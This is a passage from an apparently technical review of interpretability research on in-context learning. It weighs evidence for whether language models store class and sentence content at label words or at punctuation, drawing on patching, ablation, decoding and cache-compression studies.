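| Flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations (*R*) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning (*P*) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| *P* as a share of the natural-label margin | 51% | 48% | 47% | 42% |

Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster. With flipped labels, the smallest model has no clear preference, while the largest favours the label that the demonstrations imply by a factor of about three on average. This matches the trend that Wei and colleagues found, but the change is gradual, and even the smallest model has attention heads that read the labels. In the largest model, the meaning of the labels still accounts for more than 40% of the margin with natural labels.

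Gao and Gao attribute the trend partly to the brake heads. Besides countering the most recent label, these heads reduce the influence of word meaning, by 1.7 nats in the smallest model and by 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 in the successively larger ones. They describe this as the only quantity that rises with the flipped-label margin. But the combined effect of the reader heads also rises with each model size, from 2.1 nats to 2.6, 4.7 and 5.9. Four models aren't enough to tell which of the two causes the trend.

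In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, *R* is 7.30 and *P* is 6.75, which implies a margin of about 14 nats with natural labels and only 0.55 nats with flipped ones. Instruction tuning therefore left the balance between *R* and *P* almost unchanged. Gao and Gao reused the 189 heads from the base model without a new search, and these heads keep 79% of *R*.

They expected only *P* to rise, but both parts are about 2.5 times as large as in the base model. They interpret this as stronger reading together with stronger braking, because removing a group of unnamed heads now raises *P* by 4.9 nats instead of about 2, also a roughly 2.5-fold increase. However, a model that had become more confident in all its answers would show the same pattern, because every effect would grow by a similar factor.

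### What arbitrary labels test better

These results suggest that with meaningful labels, much of the answer can come from a route that doesn't use the content stored at label positions. This affects what an intervention can detect. Take the pair with *R* = 2.87 and *P* = 2.52, and suppose an experimenter erases everything the label positions gathered, so that *R* falls to zero:

| Labels | Margin before | Margin after | Predicted label |
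|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5.40 | 2.52 | unchanged |
| Flipped | 0.35 | −2.52 | reversed |
| Arbitrary | 1.62 | 0 | no preference |

With natural labels, label loyalty would be perfect even though the stored classes were gone. Meaningful labels can therefore hide the importance of gathering as well as exaggerate it. Arbitrary labels give a cleaner test because the model can't use word meaning to find the answer.

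Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, used unrelated words such as "far" and "boo" as labels for this reason. In Mistral-7B, they found that about 5% of attention heads significantly affect the answer, and that these heads attend most to the labels that match the new text. When they switched the heads' attention between the labels of different classes, performance dropped by 90%. If this refers to accuracy on two-class tasks such as SST-2, the model must have mostly given the opposite label, because guessing would still be right half the time. This supports the reading claim where the labels' meanings can't supply the answer, but it doesn't show how information about the class reached the label positions.

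All four original datasets have meaningful labels. The problem is probably most serious for SST-2 and AGNews, where "Positive" or "Sports" describes the texts directly. TREC's "Entity" and "Description" are vaguer, as is "Others" in EmoC, so word meaning may help less there. The attention correlations and the compression and re-weighting experiments all used these labels. Only the isolation test in LLaMA-33B used different ones, "A" and "B" on SST-2.

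GPT2-XL and GPT-J score too close to chance with such labels for the same test, which suggests that they do little of the lookup that Gao and Gao describe. It is less clear whether they rely on word meaning instead, given how poorly GPT-J did on SST-2 with random labels. Nobody has measured *R* and *P* in either model, so the even split in Qwen3-4B may not hold for them.

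## Label words and punctuation compared

According to the summary-point hypothesis, language models store a summary of the preceding text at punctuation marks and read it later. This closely resembles the anchor account, but it applies to any text, with or without demonstrations. Every label word in a few-shot prompt has punctuation or a line break beside it, so some of the evidence that label words act as anchors could reflect the role of these adjacent tokens instead.

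In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report the pattern and call it the summarization motif. Information about sentiment first collects at positions with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, periods and certain nouns, and then moves to the end of the prompt. When GPT-2 Small completed prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", this information collected at a noun, the last "movie". Later attention heads took sentiment from that word, but also directly from "incredible" and "enjoyed".

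### Sentiment stored at commas

The evidence for commas comes from testing the model Pythia-2.8b on short stories about two people. In one story, John hates parties, and avoids them, while Mark loves parties, and seeks them out. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited", and the margin between the two words measures the strength of that preference.

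Tigges and colleagues patched in activations at the commas from a story with the opposite feelings. They replaced only the values and held all attention weights fixed, because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas.

| Values replaced | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "John hates parties" and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases, with the commas kept as they were | −38% |
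| The commas alone | −37% |

The two partial effects add up to the full effect. A single comma therefore carries about as much information about John's feelings as all the words before it, at least in the values.

The relative influence of the phrases and the punctuation depended on their distance from the target position. In another version, each phrase ended with a period and irrelevant sentences followed it. With no irrelevant text, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. We can't tell from the ratio whether the periods gained influence or the phrases lost it. Demonstrations in a few-shot prompt are often further from the target position than these phrases were, so if the trend holds at those distances, we would expect the words of a demonstration to matter less than the positions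 at its end.

Tigges and colleagues then tested the model on film reviews from SST, each followed by "Review Sentiment:", without demonstrations. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. To remove sentiment from a hidden state, they erased its component along one direction, which they had already trained to flip the model's answers.

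| Ablation in Pythia-2.8b | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | −71% | −38 points |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | −18% | −18 points |
| Whole state at each comma replaced with an average comma | −17% | −19 points |

Erasing random directions at all tokens changed both measures by less than 1%.

Tigges and colleagues conclude from accuracy that nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction passes through commas (18 out of 38). Measured by the margin, the share is only a quarter (18 out of 71). Accuracy may overstate the commas' share, since a small loss of margin is enough to make the model misclassify a review it only just got right.

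The last two rows of the table are almost the same. Replacing everything at the commas did no more damage than erasing sentiment alone, so the commas seem to contribute little besides sentiment to this task.

The comparison with random directions shows that the sentiment direction matters, but not that commas matter more than other positions. Testing that would require erasing the same direction at an equal number of ordinary words. Without this control, any token that follows an emotional phrase might matter as much as the commas do.

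### How much of a sentence a period holds

Sentiment is a single number, so it holds much less information than a summary of the text. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested how much more the hidden state at a period holds in seven models, including GPT2-XL. They took the hidden state at the period after a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet" and trained a separate small transformer to write out the sentence from that one vector.

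For simple sentences of this kind, the decoder was always right, in every model and at all five depths tested. The 80 nouns and 16 verbs used allow about 100,000 different sentences, so the vector must hold about 17 bits of information, compared with the one bit needed for a two-way class such as sentiment. The decoder also typically reproduced lists of three to five nouns exactly more than 85% of the time, and longer sentences with varied grammar more than half the time.

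The score was already perfect after the first layer, when the model is unlikely to have summarised the sentence. More probably, attention leaves traces of nearby words at most positions, and a trained decoder can use even faint ones. The periods' vectors were also closer to a transcript than a summary. McCoy and colleagues could approximate them much better by recording each word's place in the sequence than by recording its grammatical role.

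McCoy and colleagues note that these tests don't show whether the language model itself uses what the decoder finds. They therefore edited hidden states in one model, GPT-OSS-20b, while it worked on tasks such as turning a sentence into the passive. When they changed a word, editing only its own position worked almost as well as editing every later position that should hold a trace of it. Editing only the word's own position worked much less well when they changed its place in the structure, for example by moving an adjective from the object to the subject.

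They infer that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity mostly at that word's position and spreads information about structure over many positions. This counts against a strong version of the summary-point hypothesis, in which later computation no longer needs the original words. However, rewriting a sentence requires its exact words and classifying it doesn't, so a model might return to the words when rewriting and use a stored class when classifying.

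The preceding text can also be recovered from tokens other than periods. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) combined one token's hidden states from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct everything before that token. They did this for many kinds of token in Wikipedia articles. Reconstruction worked best from determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation marks, and worst from nouns and adjectives. The ranking was similar in the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

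This suggests a more general rule that tokens with little content of their own take in more from their context. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, tested such a rule on 800 words in ten models. Cho also led the decoding study of colons and label words described earlier. They measured a word's own information by how far it moves the model's answers to 150 questions away from the average answer. They also placed every word in the same 128 sentence templates and compared its hidden states across them. The hidden states of words with less information of their own, such as pronouns and prepositions, varied more with the context.

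Their 16 categories of words didn't include punctuation, so applying the rule to commas is an extrapolation. If the rule does apply, a colon in a demonstration should take in more of the review than "Positive" does, because "Positive" has a meaning to preserve. That agrees with the earlier finding that the colon encodes the text better than the label word. But the measure only shows how much a hidden state changes, and a state could change a great deal without gaining anything that later layers use.

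### Deleting and zeroing punctuation

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted tokens from the text before giving it to the model. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, where the facts needed for an answer are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The table gives average accuracy over four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

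| Deleted from the text | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stopwords | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Both | 34.1% | 31.6% |

Deleting punctuation lowers scores by about one point on the short questions and four on the long texts. The larger drop on long texts could mean that summary points matter more over longer distances or, more simply, that thousands of words without sentence boundaries are hard to process.

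Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to rule out changes of meaning by having GPT-4o remove only the stopwords and punctuation marks that it classified as safe to delete. Accuracy still fell, by 2.4 points on MMLU and 4.5 on BABILong-4k. But the remaining text is unlike the models' training text, and that alone could lower accuracy. Deletion is also a poor test of storage because it removes the comma before the model has stored anything there, so the model can store the same content at the next word.

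Intervening on hidden states avoids this problem. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They fine-tuned each model on short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", each answered True, False or Unknown. Then, one layer at a time, they set the hidden states at the periods and question mark to zero to test whether those states were necessary, and set all the others to zero to test whether the punctuation states were sufficient.

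Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and in one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma it was sufficient in three layers, but no layer met both conditions.

Most of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient by itself in layer 4 (counting from zero) and the last five layers. In the example above, the question mark is also the last token of the prompt. If the model produces its answer there, the result for the last layer would hold in any transformer, because the answer would depend only on that token's hidden state. A word or a space in the same place should give the same result. The periods provide better evidence because they come earlier. They were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

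Another result shows how much damage zeroing itself can do. In layer 4, GPT-2 answered well when only the question mark remained. When the experimenters kept the question mark and restored other words, but left the periods at zero, accuracy fell as they restored more words. Restoring correct information should not hurt a model that already has enough information to answer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark. Later layers may also be unable to handle a mixture of normal and zeroed states. In either case, a collapse in accuracy after zeroing the periods doesn't prove that the periods held the missing facts.

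The researchers also run a patching test, which replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt instead of with zeros. They take a prompt that begins "Dave is nice." and replace the hidden state at its first period with the one at the period after "Ben is purple" in another prompt. They then ask "Is Ben purple?". If the model answers as though it had read that sentence, the period must have carried the fact. In GPT-2, this worked best at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate was about 20% in most layers but about 60% at layer 4. In both models, patching the words of the sentence lost its effect at about the same depth, as we would expect if the fact had moved from the words to the period. Patching the period hardly changed Gemma's answers.

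Chauhan and colleagues suspect that context window length or Gemma's training by distillation explains the difference. Fine-tuning could also explain it, because they adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters but only a small set of added ones in the other two models. Nearly every fact in the training problems ends with a period, so full fine-tuning could have taught GPT-2 to store facts there. Running the patching test on the models before fine-tuning would show whether it did.

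### Attention sinks

Punctuation may also receive heavy attention because commas and periods are common and easy to recognise, so they could serve as attention sinks, as the first token of a prompt often does. The attention map would then show where heads put unused weight, but not where the model keeps its information.

The values at a sink should be roughly the same whatever the text says, while those at a summary point should depend on the text. Replacing a sink's values with those from another prompt should therefore not change the answer. In the stories about John and Mark, replacing the commas' values changed the margin by 37%, so those commas were not merely sinks. The transfer of "Ben is purple" through a period also rules out that the period is merely a sink in GPT-2 and DeepSeek at layer 4.

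Zeroing tests can't distinguish a token that holds content from one that only acts as an attention sink. Removing a sink can disturb attention heads throughout the network even if the sink holds no content, which could be why the periods in Chauhan and colleagues' zeroing test were needed.

A position might also both act as an attention sink and hold local content. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) reports that the tokens separating images in vision-language models receive as much attention as expected of sinks, and that the first token's relative share falls when they are present. Unlike ordinary sinks, though, each of these tokens attends mainly to its own image. A delimiter that receives high attention may therefore hold local content, but the attention isn't evidence that it does.

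### Compression at separators

In both the anchor account and the summary-point hypothesis, the model gathers content at predictable positions and reads it later. The main evidence for both is that altering those positions changes the answer. Both also suggest a way to save memory. During generation, a language model caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the cache grows with the text. If a few positions hold the content that matters, the model could discard the rest. Wang and colleagues did this by keeping label words and format tokens, and others have built systems based on punctuation.

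Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, began with attention maps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which commas, periods and line breaks received more weight than nouns and verbs. In their system, each token can attend to only three groups of earlier tokens: a few at the very start of the text, all separators, and a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. Suppose the text is

```
A warm, funny film with a superb cast. The plot moves fast and
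```

and the system keeps one initial token and three neighbours. When the model processes "and", it can attend to "A", the comma, the period, "plot", "moves" and "fast", which are six of the 14 earlier tokens. Information about "superb" can arrive only through the period or by passing along a chain of neighbours. In each layer the model applies this restriction as a mask on the attention scores.

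Chen and colleagues apply the mask both to finished models, without further training, and during training. In the finished Llama-3-8B, it more than halved the cache on a set of school mathematics problems while performance stayed comparable. Small Pythia models trained with the mask reached the same loss with 28% less computation.

Anchor-based language models, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, use a similar mask. Each token can attend only to tokens in its own sentence and to a single anchor token from each earlier sentence. The anchor is either the punctuation mark that ends the sentence or a new token added there.

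The success of a model trained with such a mask is weak evidence about ordinary models. The mask blocks most other routes for information, so training has to make the separators carry whatever later tokens need. Training would do the same for other positions if the mask left those open instead. For example, the token added in anchor-based models had no role in the original model and learned to hold a sentence's content only once training required it. In an ordinary model, later tokens can still attend to "superb" directly, so the model may store less at the period, or store information there and not use it.

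The training-free version of SepLLM is relevant to ordinary models because it relies on attention patterns they had already learned. Chen and colleagues take its performance as confirmation that separators hold the content of their segments. But the system also keeps the initial tokens, which it needs as attention sinks, and the recent neighbours, which may be enough for many predictions. The result supports the hypothesis only as far as keeping separators works better than keeping the same number of other early tokens. Wang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between label words and random words. In both cases, the comparison is weak evidence if the randomly chosen tokens are much worse than a well-chosen alternative.

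### Where the two claims differ

Commas are easier to study than label words because the model must copy a label word's identity to produce the answer, while a comma has little identity to copy. Replacing a comma's state with the average state of many commas removes the content it gathered and almost nothing else. The same operation at "Positive" also removes the label's name, unless the average is over many occurrences of that one word. Much of the uncertainty about Wang and colleagues' interventions comes from this difficulty in separating a label's name from the content it gathered, and studying the commas in film reviews avoids the problem.

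The difference also affects what the position has to gather. At a label word in Gao and Gao's experiments, the gathered class only helps decide where attention goes, and the model copies a name that was there from the start. In the stories about John and Mark, the attention weights were fixed, so any effect of the commas had to come through the values. Later heads copied the sentiment itself, which had been gathered at the commas.

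Models may find punctuation by matching, as they seem to find label words, rather than use it only as a general summary. The story prompt that Tigges and colleagues used contains one comma for John's feelings and another for Mark's. The heads they studied attended heavily to the comma of the person in question, so the keys at the two commas probably differ by whose feelings are stored there. This would be much like the lookup for labels, with a person in place of the class and a feeling in place of the label's name. The experiment didn't test the keys, but one could test them by exchanging the two names and patching only the keys at the commas.

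It is also less certain that a comma holds a general digest than the name "summary point" implies. The decoder could recover nearly everything from a period, but the interventions show that the model uses particular facts, such as a person's mood or Ben's colour. Similarly, in Gao and Gao's same-class control for labels, only the class of the sentence mattered. No comparable test exists for punctuation. Such a test would keep the sentiment the same, change the rest of the sentence, and use a question about some other detail.

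The claims also differ in scope, because label words can act as anchors only in a prompt with demonstrations, whereas punctuation occurs in nearly all text. The film reviews had no demonstrations and no label words before the answer, yet removing sentiment at the commas still lowered accuracy. A model could therefore process a few-shot prompt as it does ordinary text, collecting a review's sentiment at its commas and final period before any label appears.

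Based on the depths reported so far, the label word could collect this information from the period. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, facts reached the first period by about layer 4, while the class reached the label positions in Qwen's middle layers. These are different models and tasks, so the order is only suggestive. The period also can't be an essential stage in few-shot classification, because deleting punctuation and other stopwords from the demonstrations' texts changed average accuracy by less than a point in the tests of performance-critical tokens.

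### Testing whether a delimiter does the label's work

In the sentiment prompt, "Positive" comes after a colon and before a line break. The model's representation at the colon can contain information about the review but not the label, which comes later, while its representation at the line break can contain information about both. When an experiment finds information "at the label", the result may therefore depend partly on the colon, which supplies that information, or on the line break, which collects it afterwards. Four kinds of experiment could separate these effects from the label's, and researchers have run parts of each.

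The template test on SST-2 described earlier showed that the model can do without either the colon or the line break, since deleting an essential character should have ruined accuracy. The test doesn't rule out that the model uses these characters when they are present, because another token can take over their role when they are missing, just as the word after a missing comma can.

**Moving the label.** The label can come before its text:

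```
bar: The soup arrived cold.
foo: The band played beautifully.
```

In this order, which Min and colleagues' channel method uses, "bar" can't gather any information about the soup. The period and line break at the end of each demonstration can still record which label went with which kind of sentence. If delimiters can gather this information in place of the label, the model should learn arbitrary labels about as well in this order as when the label follows the sentence.

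Kim and colleagues found that, with meaningful labels, correct labels mattered less in this order than in the usual one. This suggests the delimiters don't fully replace the label word, though the two methods also score answers differently. Arbitrary labels would make the test much clearer.

A less drastic change would move the label away from both delimiters, as in "The soup arrived cold. I would call this one bar, for now". Researchers could then check whether later heads still attend to "bar" or attend to the comma and line break instead. None of the studies discussed here has tried this.

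Gao and Gao's patching experiment rules out the arrow before the label as the source of the effect, because the earlier arrows kept their original activations. The line break after the label is harder to rule out, because once a label position has changed, the line break can copy the change in the next layer and pass it to the end of the prompt. Some of the effect came directly from the label, since patching only the keys that eight heads read at the label positions also changed the margin. One could measure how much of the effect passes through the line breaks by patching the label positions while holding the line breaks at their original values.

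Bakalova and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment in Gemma-2 2B. They cut all routes that carried information about the words through earlier arrows or line breaks, and with ten demonstrations the model kept most of its accuracy. The delimiters still marked the format, but the model didn't need them to store content.

Decoding gives a similar result in Gemma-1 2B, where the features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found after a completed example were active almost entirely at the output word and hardly at all at the line break. Both results are strong evidence for the output word over its neighbours, but they come mostly from word pairs such as a country and its capital. The input in these pairs is only a word or two, and intermediate storage would be more useful for a whole review.

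The most direct test for classification would block the colon, the label word and the line break from attending to the review, one at a time and in the same layers. Each demonstration has one of each, so each test would block nearly the same number of connections. The blocking tests in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* cover part of this, but they didn't block the label word or the line break from attending to the text.

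The line break needs its own condition because hiding the template did much less harm when the line breaks stayed visible. This condition would prevent the line break from attending to the text and the label, while leaving the line break itself visible. If accuracy held, the line break would only be marking where each demonstration ends. If accuracy fell as far as it does when the label word can't attend to the text, the line break would also be storing content, and the anchor account would have to include it.
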